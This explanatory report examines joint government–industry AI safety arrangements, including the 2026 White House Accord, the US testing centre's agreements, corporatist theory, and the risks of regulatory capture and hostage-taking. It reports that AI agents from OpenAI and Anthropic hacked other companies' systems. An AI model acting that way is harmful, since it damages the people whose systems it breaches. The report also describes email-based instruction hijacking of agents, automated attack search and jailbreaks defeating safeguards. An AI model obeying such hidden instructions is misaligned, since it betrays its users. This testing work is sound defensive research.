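# Joint government–industry bodies for AI safety, and the risks of capture and hostage-taking

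## What joint safety bodies are and what each side brings

A joint safety body is a standing arrangement, negotiated rather than imposed, in which government and companies work together on safety. One such body met on 3 December 2026, bringing together members of the Trump administration's AI task force and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They met to discuss carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge the companies had signed in September ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). According to CNA (2026), the two sides set dates for some of the promised controls, including hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year. CNA lists SpaceX where reports of the signing listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Accord has no legal force, so a company that misses one of these dates would not be breaking the law.

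### The terms

In a voluntary commitment such as the Accord, a company publishes a promise to a government, but no law requires the company to make or keep it. Supermarkets make such promises about salt. If a chain promises the health ministry that it will cut the salt in its bread by a fifth and hasn't done so two years later, the ministry can complain but cannot fine the chain.

Corporatism is a system in which the state gives selected interest organisations a recognised share in making or carrying out policy, and expects them to make their members comply. In a typical case, a government worried about inflation calls in the union federation and the employers' association, they agree on a ceiling for pay rises, and each organisation then has to keep its own members under it. The term fits the AI arrangements only loosely, since each company signed the Accord for itself and no association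 is responsible for those that didn't sign.

A pay round of this kind is also typical work for a tripartite body, which classically brings together government, employers and unions. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, seats all three. In regulation, the three parties are the regulator, the firms and a public interest group. The December meeting had only two parties, officials and companies. They jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and CNA's list of participants includes no outsider who might have questioned it.

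Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its actions or influence, steers the public body that regulates it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. This can happen without bribery. For example, a restaurant inspector who hopes to work for the biggest chain in town might start calling the chain before her visits, and after a few years come to regard this as ordinary courtesy.

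Hostage-taking means using something the other side depends on (access, contracts, licences, publication) to extract concessions on another matter. For example, a landlord might refuse to fix the boiler until the tenant drops a complaint about the deposit.

Capture and hostage-taking can look the same from outside. Suppose a government testing unit finds a dangerous flaw in a model and publishes nothing. If the unit is captured, its staff have come to think their job is to raise such problems privately with the company. In a hostage case, the staff still want to publish, but the company has let them know that it will withhold its next model from testing if they do. Officials can also threaten a company, for instance by hinting that its contracts depend on its silence. New staff or a seat for a public interest group may help a captured unit, but they do little for a coerced one, which needs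 a way to access models without the company's permission. A unit that gives in to threats for long enough will probably stop writing up its findings for publication, at which point it is captured as well.

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre shows how hard it is to diagnose capture in practice. The centre, which evaluates AI models, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the centre's findings could be muted in deference to the industry, which would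 be capture. But secrecy on national security grounds or a shortage of staff could also explain why it stopped publishing. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

### What each side holds

Companies control access to their models, so an outside tester who wants to evaluate one before its public release has to get it from the developer. This kind of evaluation is called pre-deployment testing. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the centre's parent institute, CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can learn little about whether a model could carry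 out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one.

Companies also have the compute (the hardware that trains and runs the models) and most of the people who understand these systems. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and it has to cover both salaries and machines. The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The Associated Press reports that the government hired and fired one within days in April 2026, and that the successor resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute now fills in.

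Companies also bring knowledge of incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps without human prompting, hacked into other companies' systems. The first people to know of such an event are normally the developer's own staff or the victim's. The new federal task force will examine whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches and hacking incidents, according to its reported charter, which Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises. This suggests that no general federal duty of this kind exists yet.

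Of the things the government brings, classified threat information is the most directly relevant to safety work. A company can measure whether its model finds software flaws, but it does not know which flaws a foreign intelligence service is currently exploiting. NIST's agreements allow testing in classified environments. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that goes further, with classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency (NSA), as described in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

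The government's other assets have less to do with safety:

- Contracts. In an openly hostile piece, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the companies appear as firms that still need Trump for "massive government contracts". The tone is polemical, but the dependence is real enough for any firm that sells to the Pentagon.
- Export licences. These matter most to Nvidia, which needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell its most advanced chips to China. The testing centre sits in the same department.
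- Legal protection. A government can offer a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report an incident from some or all of the legal consequences. It also decides whom to prosecute. The June order tells the Attorney General to give priority to cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) sets out. The target is presumably criminals, though a developer whose own agent has broken into a stranger's network may read that line with some attention.
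- The power to legislate. Political scientists call the credible prospect that the state will legislate if negotiation fails the shadow of hierarchy. In 2023 the Biden administration announced the first company commitments together with plans for an executive order and a bipartisan law.

Most of the people who hold these assets don't do the testing. An evaluator at the centre cannot grant a contract or drop a prosecution, and has little to offer a company apart from expertise and clearance. The White House can combine all these assets in a single offer. The leadership of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that follows up the Accord, suggests how. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is Director of National Intelligence, and his vice chairs include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. This makes the government a stronger negotiator,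 but it also brings the means for hostage-taking into the safety talks.

### Four types of arrangement

Joint safety work in AI comes in four types, which differ in what the parties negotiate.

| What the parties negotiate | AI example | Parties | Legal force | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | The US testing centre's agreements of May 2026 | The centre; Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Signed agreements that no federal law obliges a developer to enter | NIST announced no exit terms |
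| Signed commitment | The Accord of September 2026 | The president; Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | None | Any company, without legal penalty |
| Industry forum with official backing | The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026 | The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA; AI and infrastructure companies | The order binds the agencies only | Companies, presumably whenever they like |
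| Code of practice under a law | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office; 26 companies at the start | None of its own, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding | Any signatory, at any time |

The clearinghouse is the least familiar of these. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The agencies need the companies' tools and the infrastructure operators' cooperation to do this.

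A company can leave the European code whenever it wants, the European Commission confirms, but it must then satisfy the AI Act, the EU's AI law, some other way. A company that leaves the Accord has no further obligations, at least under the Accord. The European code itself adds no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025). It gives companies a way to show that they meet duties they already have under the AI Act, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Companies may also sign individual chapters, but they then can't cite the chapters they skipped as proof of compliance, as *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported.

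Companies evidently decide separately whether to join each arrangement, and no arrangement includes all of them. Meta signed the Accord but announced that it would not sign the European code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Microsoft signed the code and a testing agreement, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its chief executive among the guests at the White House signing who did not sign the Accord, along with the heads of AMD and Palantir and the founder of Amazon.

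### From July 2023 to December 2026

American AI policy moved from voluntary commitments to binding requirements and back. The executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, and developers' cooperation has been voluntary since then. The declarations from international AI summits changed in a similar way. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration focused heavily on safety, while the 2026 New Delhi declaration praised "industry-led voluntary measures".

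- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Eight more companies join them.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the order with testing and reporting duties.
- November 2023: Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
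- July 2024: Apple joins the White House commitments as the sixteenth company.
- August 2024: The US testing centre announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- June 2025: The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- 1 August 2025: The Commission names the code's first 26 signatories.
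- February 2026: Governments issue the New Delhi Declaration.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the older ones.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary government review before release.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six company leaders sign the Accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 5 November 2026: The Justice Department launches its own task force on criminal and foreign misuse of AI.
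- 3 December 2026: Officials and signatories set dates for the Accord.

### Why governments negotiate

A government that wants safer AI may prefer negotiating with companies to writing and enforcing rules, partly because it does not know enough to write them. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check the final result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made along the way. Officials who cannot yet measure an agent's safety will struggle to set a legal standard for it. Clayton has pointed to finance as his model. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that financial supervisors, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, developed their models of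 risk jointly with the firms. But a government can also compel companies to provide the information it lacks, as the 2023 order tried to do with its reporting duties.

Speed is another reason. NIST says it drafted its testing agreements to be flexible enough for rapid responses to new advances, and two parties can amend an agreement faster than a parliament can pass a statute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment, with aims other than limiting their legal risk, and can use one approach across countries with different legal systems. They note that governments also give something up, because without penalties a company may decline to sign, sign and only partly comply, or do nothing and still benefit from a good reputation. Negotiation can also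 be slow. The European code went through three drafts and came out about two months late.

The remaining motive is fear of losing an industry, or of losing a race to another country's industry. This is clearest in the history of the June order. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the text could hurt American competitiveness. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before release, and the version Trump signed gives it 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The review applies only to developers who choose to submit a model. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the Accord the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.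 Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and described AI as a contest with China that would have a winner and a loser, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

The fear that regulation will drive AI firms abroad is better founded for some companies than for others, because firms that ask for rules are unlikely to leave when they get them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down the danger of runaway AI, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called that same month for the leading firms to slow down. El Cronista notes that some industry leaders had asked Washington for federal regulation in the weeks before Trump ruled it out.

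## The corporatist bargain between states and organised interests

Political scientists have studied standing bargains between governments and private organisations mainly in European labour markets and farming, where some lasted for most of the twentieth century. In June 1932, after the depression had hit farming hard, Sweden's parliament gave the main farmers' association the right to charge fees on non-members' products and to set up price cartels through cooperative dairies. Farmers then joined in large numbers, according to *Still Corporatism in Scandinavia?* (Blom-Hansen 2000), a survey of research on the region. The government wanted stable prices, and it could now deal with one body instead of every farm in the country.

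*Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter, 1974) gives the standard definition of corporatism. Under corporatism, a small number of organisations represent society's interests, one for each functional category (farming, say, or metalwork). Membership is compulsory, and the organisations are ordered in a hierarchy and don't compete with each other. The state recognises or licenses them, and sometimes creates them, and gives each the sole right to represent its category. In return, they accept certain controls on whom they choose as leaders and what they ask for. Under pluralism, by contrast, any number of voluntary groups compete and the state sponsors none of them.

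Both are ideal types. Brazil and Portugal, then dictatorships, came closest to the corporatist one, but Schmitter also found its main features in Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands. He warned that the word "corporatist" would be of little use for comparing countries if people kept using it as a synonym for "fascist".

### What the state gives and what it gets

The state first recognises a particular association as the representative of employers or farmers. The German sociologist Claus Offe called this the attribution of public status and distinguished several forms. The state can fund an association, define whom it represents, regulate how its leaders relate to its members, or give it a role in making and carrying out policy. Each form both benefits and constrains the association. Streeck (1983), in *Between Pluralism and Corporatism*, describes a fairly mild version in West Germany,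 where the state can help business associations by setting rules of political influence that favour them, and the associations' staff often give officials information and expert advice.

Once a state recognises an organised interest, it often gives that interest a seat on a public body. From 1903, Swedish local governments ran labour exchanges, which matched workers with jobs, under boards that included both unions and employers. From 1907, the central government supported only exchanges with such a board.

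A state can even give an industry's own associations a monopoly on regulating it. In the 1930s the Danish state left the farmers' own organisations to regulate farm exports, and they set up commissions with the sole right to do this and to collect compulsory fees for it. An association with these powers in effect governs its trade. Streeck and Schmitter (1985), in *Private interest government*, suggested that such arrangements might be a more viable alternative to both the free market and state intervention, and asked whether states could hand some of their responsibilities to the associations of particular sectors.

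In return, the organisation offers moderation and compliance. A union federation that would like a pay rise of 8 per cent might settle for 5, and then has to keep its members from striking for the rest. Leaders can promise restraint that their members refuse to show, so governments have often tried to strengthen the leaders. When Swedish civil servants demanded the right to strike in the 1960s, the state agreed on condition that their organisations moved decisions about conflicts up to the central leadership. The political scientist Leif Lewin argued that "if there are no peak organizations, every wise government should create them." A peak organisation is the association at the top of such a hierarchy, and its members are usually other associations.

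The state does not always get the moderation it bargains for. PerOla Öberg, a Swedish political scientist, examined 17 situations since the early 1920s in which Swedish blue-collar unions, white-collar unions, farmers' organisations and the temperance movement were especially likely to moderate their demands and discipline their members. Blom-Hansen reports that they often did moderate, but not always, and that in some cases taking part made their demands more radical. The outcome depended on, among other things, whether an opposing organised interest existed, how far apart the main actors' interests were, and public opinion. Since Öberg chose the most favourable cases he could find, the record in ordinary politics is probably worse.

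Öberg saw the arrangement as an exchange of power in which the state gains legitimacy for its policy and the organisation gains influence over it. The organisation must be able to control opinion among the people it represents, and the state must be able to guarantee the organisation real influence. In 2011 Öberg and several co-authors returned to the idea in *Disrupted Exchange and Declining Corporatism*, which compares Denmark, Norway and Sweden over time. Corporatism survives in all three countries but has declined. The paper attributes the decline to governments and interest groups each having less control than they once did over what the other wants. There is little to exchange when, for example, a minister cannot get a deal through parliament or a union has lost half its members.

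### Members and officials want different things

A business association's members want something in return for their dues, and the association has to offer officials something in return for access and influence. Schmitter and Streeck (1981), in *The Organization of Business Interests*, called these pressures the logic of membership and the logic of influence, and expected most business associations to be a compromise between the two. An association that only provided services to its members would be much like an ordinary firm, while one that only policed them on the state's behalf would be closer to a private government.

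A person's role in an association doesn't always determine which logic they follow. Paid managers have reason to lean towards officials, because offering them the members' compliance brings the association money and security, but a manager who hopes for a job in a member firm will look after that firm. An elected chairman with political ambitions also has reasons to lean towards officials.

Business associations also start from a weaker position than unions. Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal argued that workers depend on acting together to get what they want, while owners of capital do best by responding individually to the market. A large firm that dislikes its association's stance can go to the ministry directly. Schmitter and Streeck add that company heads are used to giving orders to people much like the association's staff, and tend to treat the staff as subordinates.

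The longer an association works with officials, the more it depends on them. They may provide its public standing, part of its income and the early information that makes membership worth paying for. Members may then suspect that the staff won't risk these benefits on their behalf. Research on the Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF) suggests that such suspicions can be justified. SAF opposed rising public spending, but when the political scientist Bo Rothstein checked how its representatives had behaved on the boards of five state agencies between 1974 and 1983, he could not find one instance in which they had worked for a smaller budget or less activity. They stayed on these boards for a long time, usually up to 15 years, which Rothstein thought made them more likely to "go native".

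Members who have lost trust in their association can revolt against its leaders, leave, or found a rival, as Swedish dockworkers did in 1972 when they broke away from the transport workers' union. Leaving or founding a rival is worth much less if the state has granted the association a monopoly. A Swedish farmer who stayed outside the association in the 1930s still had to pay its fees, and a rival association would have lacked its powers. Members in this position can try to take over the organisation and withdraw it from the arrangement entirely, which is roughly what happened at SAF.

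### The Swedish employers leave

SAF had been part of the Swedish system almost from its beginnings. For many years it negotiated national pay agreements with LO, the blue-collar union confederation. In 1938 the two signed the Saltsjöbaden Agreement, the basic agreement of the Swedish labour market. Kjellberg notes that they did so under the threat of state regulation. The agreement is thus an early case of bargaining in the shadow of hierarchy. SAF also sat with LO and TCO, the white-collar confederation, on the boards of state agencies, including those for the labour market and occupational safety.

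These boards had considerable power, at least according to the employers who wanted to leave them. Göran Tunhammar, who became SAF's president in 1990, said that the roughly 40 agencies with authority to issue regulations produced about three times as many as the government and parliament combined. SAF's chairman, Ulf Laurin, claimed that more than a third of the national budget passed through such bodies.

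Laurin told SAF's magazine in September 1990 that the role of "hostage" did not feel good and that the employers were usually outvoted. SAF was a hostage in the sense that its seat tied it to decisions it had opposed and made business appear to have agreed to them. Tunhammar gave an example from occupational safety, where he said many of the agency's rules probably went beyond what the law allowed. When anyone pointed this out, he said, the agency replied that the interested parties had agreed to the rules.

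SAF had officially opposed seats for interest organisations on agency boards since 1985, without result. An internal memorandum of 1990 concluded that more campaigning would not work in the foreseeable future and that SAF should harden its approach. In 1991 its board decided to withdraw unilaterally, and several thousand SAF representatives left their posts on public boards. Laurin argued publicly that Sweden's powerful interest organisations, employers' associations among them, had won benefits for their members to the detriment of the common good. He also said that the system blurred the government's responsibility for its decisions and held back economic change. In 1992 parliament voted to restructure the boards that SAF had left, and the unions lost their seats as well.

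Researchers disagree about why SAF left. Rothstein and Bergström argued that the state had failed to keep its side of the bargain, because decisions had moved from the boards to the agencies' directors during the 1980s and a seat brought SAF less and less influence. *Undermining corporatism*, Johansson's study of SAF's archives, concludes that the officials who pushed for withdrawal thought the boards were powerful and wanted the unions off them. In 1984 an internal paper noted that the employers' participation gave legitimacy to the unions' participation. In 1989 Janerik Larsson, who later became SAF's director of information, predicted that the labour market board would fall "like a house of cards" if SAF left. Tunhammar told SAF's board in 1991 that there was "a point" in LO losing its legitimacy. SAF also had an alternative to the boards. Since 1978 it had been building up a lobbying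 unit and a think tank, Timbro, and it expected to have the advantage over the unions in this kind of politics.

Johansson makes a good case that there was a plan. But his evidence comes from the people who wanted to leave, whom he describes as a minority in SAF during the 1980s, and he deliberately left out the statements of the many sceptics. His evidence is therefore clearer about what the campaigners wanted than about why a divided organisation went along with them. The declining value of the seats may well have helped persuade the others.

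SAF planned to increase its informal contacts with the agencies after leaving their boards, and to stay in touch with any businesspeople who sat on the new boards in a personal capacity. The labour market agency got a board of such personal members, and the organisations moved to an advisory body. Rothstein and Bergström interviewed the people involved and found that the organisations' positions had hardened. Since the organisations no longer had to reach a compromise, their representatives mostly stated their positions at meetings without really discussing them. The representatives also found it difficult to clear these positions with their own organisations beforehand.

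At about the same time, SAF gave up central pay bargaining, which it decided to do in 1990 and did in 1991. Eurofound's *Merger creates Confederation of Swedish Enterprise* attributes this mainly to the employers' wish to fit pay more closely to each sector. According to Svallfors (2016), a less visible kind of politics replaced the old structures, one that elites still drive and in which money has more influence. SAF's exit was not the only cause of this change. Some of the decline had also come earlier, because from around 1980 party politicians had been displacing interest organisations on the commissions that prepare Swedish legislation.

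### When pacts form and when they last

Corporatism has been strongest in small countries. *The Changing Political Economies of Small West European Countries* lists eight highly corporatist ones: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Peter Katzenstein gave the best-known explanation in *Small States in World Markets* (1985). He argued that because small countries depend on trade and cannot set its terms, their governments, unions and employers share a reason to adapt quickly and to compensate those who lose out.

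It is less clear why such bargains come and go. Grote and Schmitter admit in *The renaissance of national corporatism* that academics took up the concept in the mid-1970s, just as the practice had peaked. The practice declined through the 1980s, and many observers announced its end, but it came back in the 1990s. Much of the revival took the form of social pacts, which are agreements between a government, unions and usually employers on matters such as pay, pensions or labour law. Italy, Ireland, Spain and Portugal all had such pacts despite lacking the centralised organisations that the older theory had treated as a requirement. Oscar Molina and Martin Rhodes concluded in 2002 that researchers should pay more attention to the political exchange itself and less to the structure of the organisations.

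Later comparative work, including a 2011 volume on European social pacts by Sabina Avdagic, Rhodes and Jelle Visser, found that governments tend to seek pacts when they face serious economic problems and are politically weak. A government with a secure majority can usually pass an unpopular reform without help, but a minority government or a shaky coalition wants the unions to share the blame, or at least not to organise protests. Ireland's partnership began in 1987 under a minority government in a fiscal crisis. It was renewed several times over two decades and broke down in 2009 during the next crisis, when the government cut public sector pay without the unions' agreement.

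Pacts start because one side is weak. If that side recovers, or finds it can get what it wants alone, it has less reason to continue. A pact is more likely to last if every party is still better off in it after the original emergency has passed.

### How well AI fits

Little scholarly work seems to apply corporatist theory to AI companies. Comparing the White House Accord with Schmitter's definition of corporatism suggests one reason.

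| Trait | The Accord |
|---|---|
| Small number of organisations | Yes, six |
| One organisation per category | No, five competing developers and a chipmaker |
| Compulsory membership | No |
| No competition between members | No |
| Hierarchy | No, each company signed for itself |
| Recognition by the state | Yes, though informal |
| Monopoly of representation | No, Microsoft did not sign and has its own testing agreement |
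| Controls on leaders and demands | None announced |

By this definition, neither the Accord nor a testing agreement with a single firm is corporatist. Schmitter and Streeck recognised that a firm can press the state for advantages of its own, and they treated this as a way of bypassing associations. Cawson, in *What Is Corporatism*, quotes a looser definition that doesn't require associations. It comes from J. T. Winkler, who in 1976 described an economy in which the state directs mostly private businesses according to the principles of "unity, order, nationalism and success". Trump's talk of winning a contest with China would fit nationalism and success, but under Winkler's definition the state gives businesses orders, and the Accord has no legal force.

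*Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) describes strictly liberal systems as ones in which the state tolerates organised groups on condition that they stick to lobbying parliament and claim no part in authoritative decisions. AI companies that agree safety controls with a government task force do more than lobby. Corporatist theory is therefore useful for its account of the exchange between states and organised interests, though its usual participants are missing here.

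The AI industry has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, but it is not a party to the Accord. With only a handful of firms involved, the government hardly needs an association to gather them. Firms should also find it easier to deliver what they promise, since a chief executive has much more power over employees than a union federation has over its members. Binding firms outside the agreement is harder. The Swedish parliament made farmers outside the association pay its fees, whereas a developer that didn't sign the Accord has no obligations under it. The two logics also apply differently, because a single firm has no member firms to revolt. Its investors and staff can put pressure on its leaders, but investors and staff may want quite different things.

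The Accord has no seat for labour or the public, and so no organised interest to counterbalance the companies. Norway's forum for offshore oil safety includes the unions. On the Swedish boards the employers also faced the unions, and having an opposing organised interest was one of the things that made Öberg's organisations more likely to moderate their demands. The economist Mancur Olson argued that very large organisations behave better because they represent so much of society that they bear much of the harm they cause. A union federation covering most of a country's workers will think about inflation, since its own members have to pay the higher prices. Six companies bear only a small part of the damage if one of their models helps someone shut down a hospital.

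A company may accept a costly measure if its competitors have to accept it too. Schmitter and Streeck report a remark by the political economist Manfred Groser that even an owner who favours some redistribution wants to be sure that other owners contribute their share, which is why owners need an association that can hold them all to it. The same applies to a developer that would delay a model for more testing if its rivals did too. No association can make the leading companies slow down together, as Amodei wants them to, so the government is the only party to the Accord that could check on all the others.

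**International mobility.** Katzenstein's small states show that open borders need not prevent a bargain. But the governments there bargained mostly with national organisations, such as union federations, which can't move abroad. Schmitter and Streeck noted that transnational corporations have a strong bargaining position with national governments. Meta signed the Accord but refused the European code, which shows that a company can choose which governments it makes promises to. This is probably a bigger problem for the EU than for the US government, because the American companies have most of their people and much of their computing power in the United States and depend on its government in other ways.

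An American president can offer companies influence over policy, but a successor can undo that policy, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. This gives companies less reason to make demanding promises in return. The government also has less to bargain with because Trump has already promised freedom from regulation, one of the main things an industry would normally accept restraint to get. He could still go back on this promise, and he has other things to offer.

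The finding about weak governments applies here only with some adjustment. Trump's government is weak in that its testing centre is short of money and depends on developers for access. Trump did not need the companies to share the blame for an unpopular law, since he had ruled out federal regulation anyway. A government that lacks expertise and access will stay dependent until it pays for its own experts and finds a way to inspect models without asking developers, whereas one that is short of votes may recover at the next election.

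## Government testing agreements with AI companies

All five developers that have agreed to let the US testing centre examine their models before release did so voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding in 2024, which record what the parties intend to do together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these agreements as not legally binding. A developer that stopped sending its models would be breaking a promise, but the centre could not take it to court.

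### The public terms

NIST's announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing them. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the 2024 memoranda would give the centre access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The centre and the companies would also jointly study how to measure and reduce a model's risks.

By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new versions follow instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the AI Action Plan, a set of more than 90 policy actions that the White House released in July 2025. Their wording is not public, but the emphasis of NIST's statements shifted from safety risks and ways to mitigate them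 in 2024 to national security and "the state of international AI competition" in 2026. Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing, so companies now take their questions to the same people who look for flaws in their models.

NIST (2026) gave a fuller account of the terms in slides for an advisory committee in March. A memorandum gives the centre privileged access to models before and after deployment. The two sides share evaluation results confidentially, to improve safeguards and testing methods. The company also waives its terms of service so that testers can look for security problems and try to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to do things its developer trained it to refuse. The slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". This could mean three laboratories, at a time when NIST had announced only two, or three kinds of partner.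 (The GSA, or General Services Administration, does much of the federal government's buying.)

Some of the terms that would matter most in a dispute remain unknown, including how many days the testers get, whether the centre may publish a result over a company's objection, and how either side can end the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier company. More frontier companies were added in May 2026, but Meta was not among them.

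### A test from hand-over to release

Before a test can start, the developer has to decide whether a new model differs enough from the last one to count as major, and when to tell the centre about it. If it waits until the week before release, the centre has to choose between a rushed test and no test. The centre's staff can complain, but nothing in the public terms lets them hold back the release, and if they refuse to do a rushed test, they learn nothing about the model.

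The developer then supplies the model, ideally both the version meant for the public and one without safeguards, because only the public version shows how hard it is to bypass the safeguards. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with limited or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. NIST says that developers do this "frequently", so they may not always do it. The centre can ask for another version, but the developer decides whether to send it.

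The centre chooses the tests. Some measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and run automatically. Others check for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The centre relies on other agencies for these, through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of November 2024: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. A unit of the centre's size could hardly do this work alone. Someone has to know how a nuclear weapon works to judge whether a model's answer about it is correct, and most of the people who know are in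 the Energy Department's laboratories.

The centre has also developed tests for AI agents. An agent that reads a user's email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message, as if they came from the user. To study this hijacking, the centre built a replica of Google Workspace, Google's office software, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first experiments in January 2025. It has since built a system that searches for attacks automatically, using an evolutionary algorithm to repeatedly vary the ones that work best. The system measures how much effort it takes to break a given model. This is more informative than a score on a fixed list of attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist everything on the list and still leave it open to an attacker who adapts.

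Outside groups supply some of the centre's test material. The centre has research agreements with organisations including the evaluation group METR, the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which can give it access to private benchmarks. A benchmark that has never been public is valuable because developers cannot have trained their models on it, even by accident.

A developer has little say over this and may be unable to check the result of a classified test. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks it intends to use. Staff without a security clearance presumably can't see the questions their own model failed. The centre can't act on a bad result, so this might worry the companies less than it otherwise would.

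The centre reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. In 2024 NIST planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI this feedback in close collaboration with the British institute, and it now describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements". The taskforce also aims to distribute findings to the national security agencies for their own use, and some of these agencies buy AI. NIST has also announced a memorandum between the centre and the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation. A company that ignores a serious flaw might therefore have to explain it later to a customer who has read the report, and that prospect is probably more persuasive than anything the centre can say by itself.

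The developer also decides whether to release the model. Under the agreements the government can advise against a release, but no announced term lets it stop one. The government does have other powers, and in June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the ban lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's concerns. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to impose the ban. It also cites a Politico report that Chris Fall, then the testing centre's director, was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access.

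It is unclear whether the centre's own tests contributed to the ban. Even so, the case changes what a developer risks by cooperating. The centre's director worked for the department that imposed the compulsory measure, and he negotiated over it with a company that gives his staff its models voluntarily. A developer has a reason to hand over less if it expects a worrying result to reach the people who control exports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

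### The halt to public reports

Publishing the results is the last step of a test and the one the public depends on. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Car testers need little help from the manufacturer because anyone can buy a car, but a tester who needs an unreleased AI model has to stay on good terms with its developer.

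The agreements have nevertheless led to some publications. In November 2024, the American and British institutes jointly published their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the month before. In most of the American tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards. This finding was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, but the company did not end its agreement.

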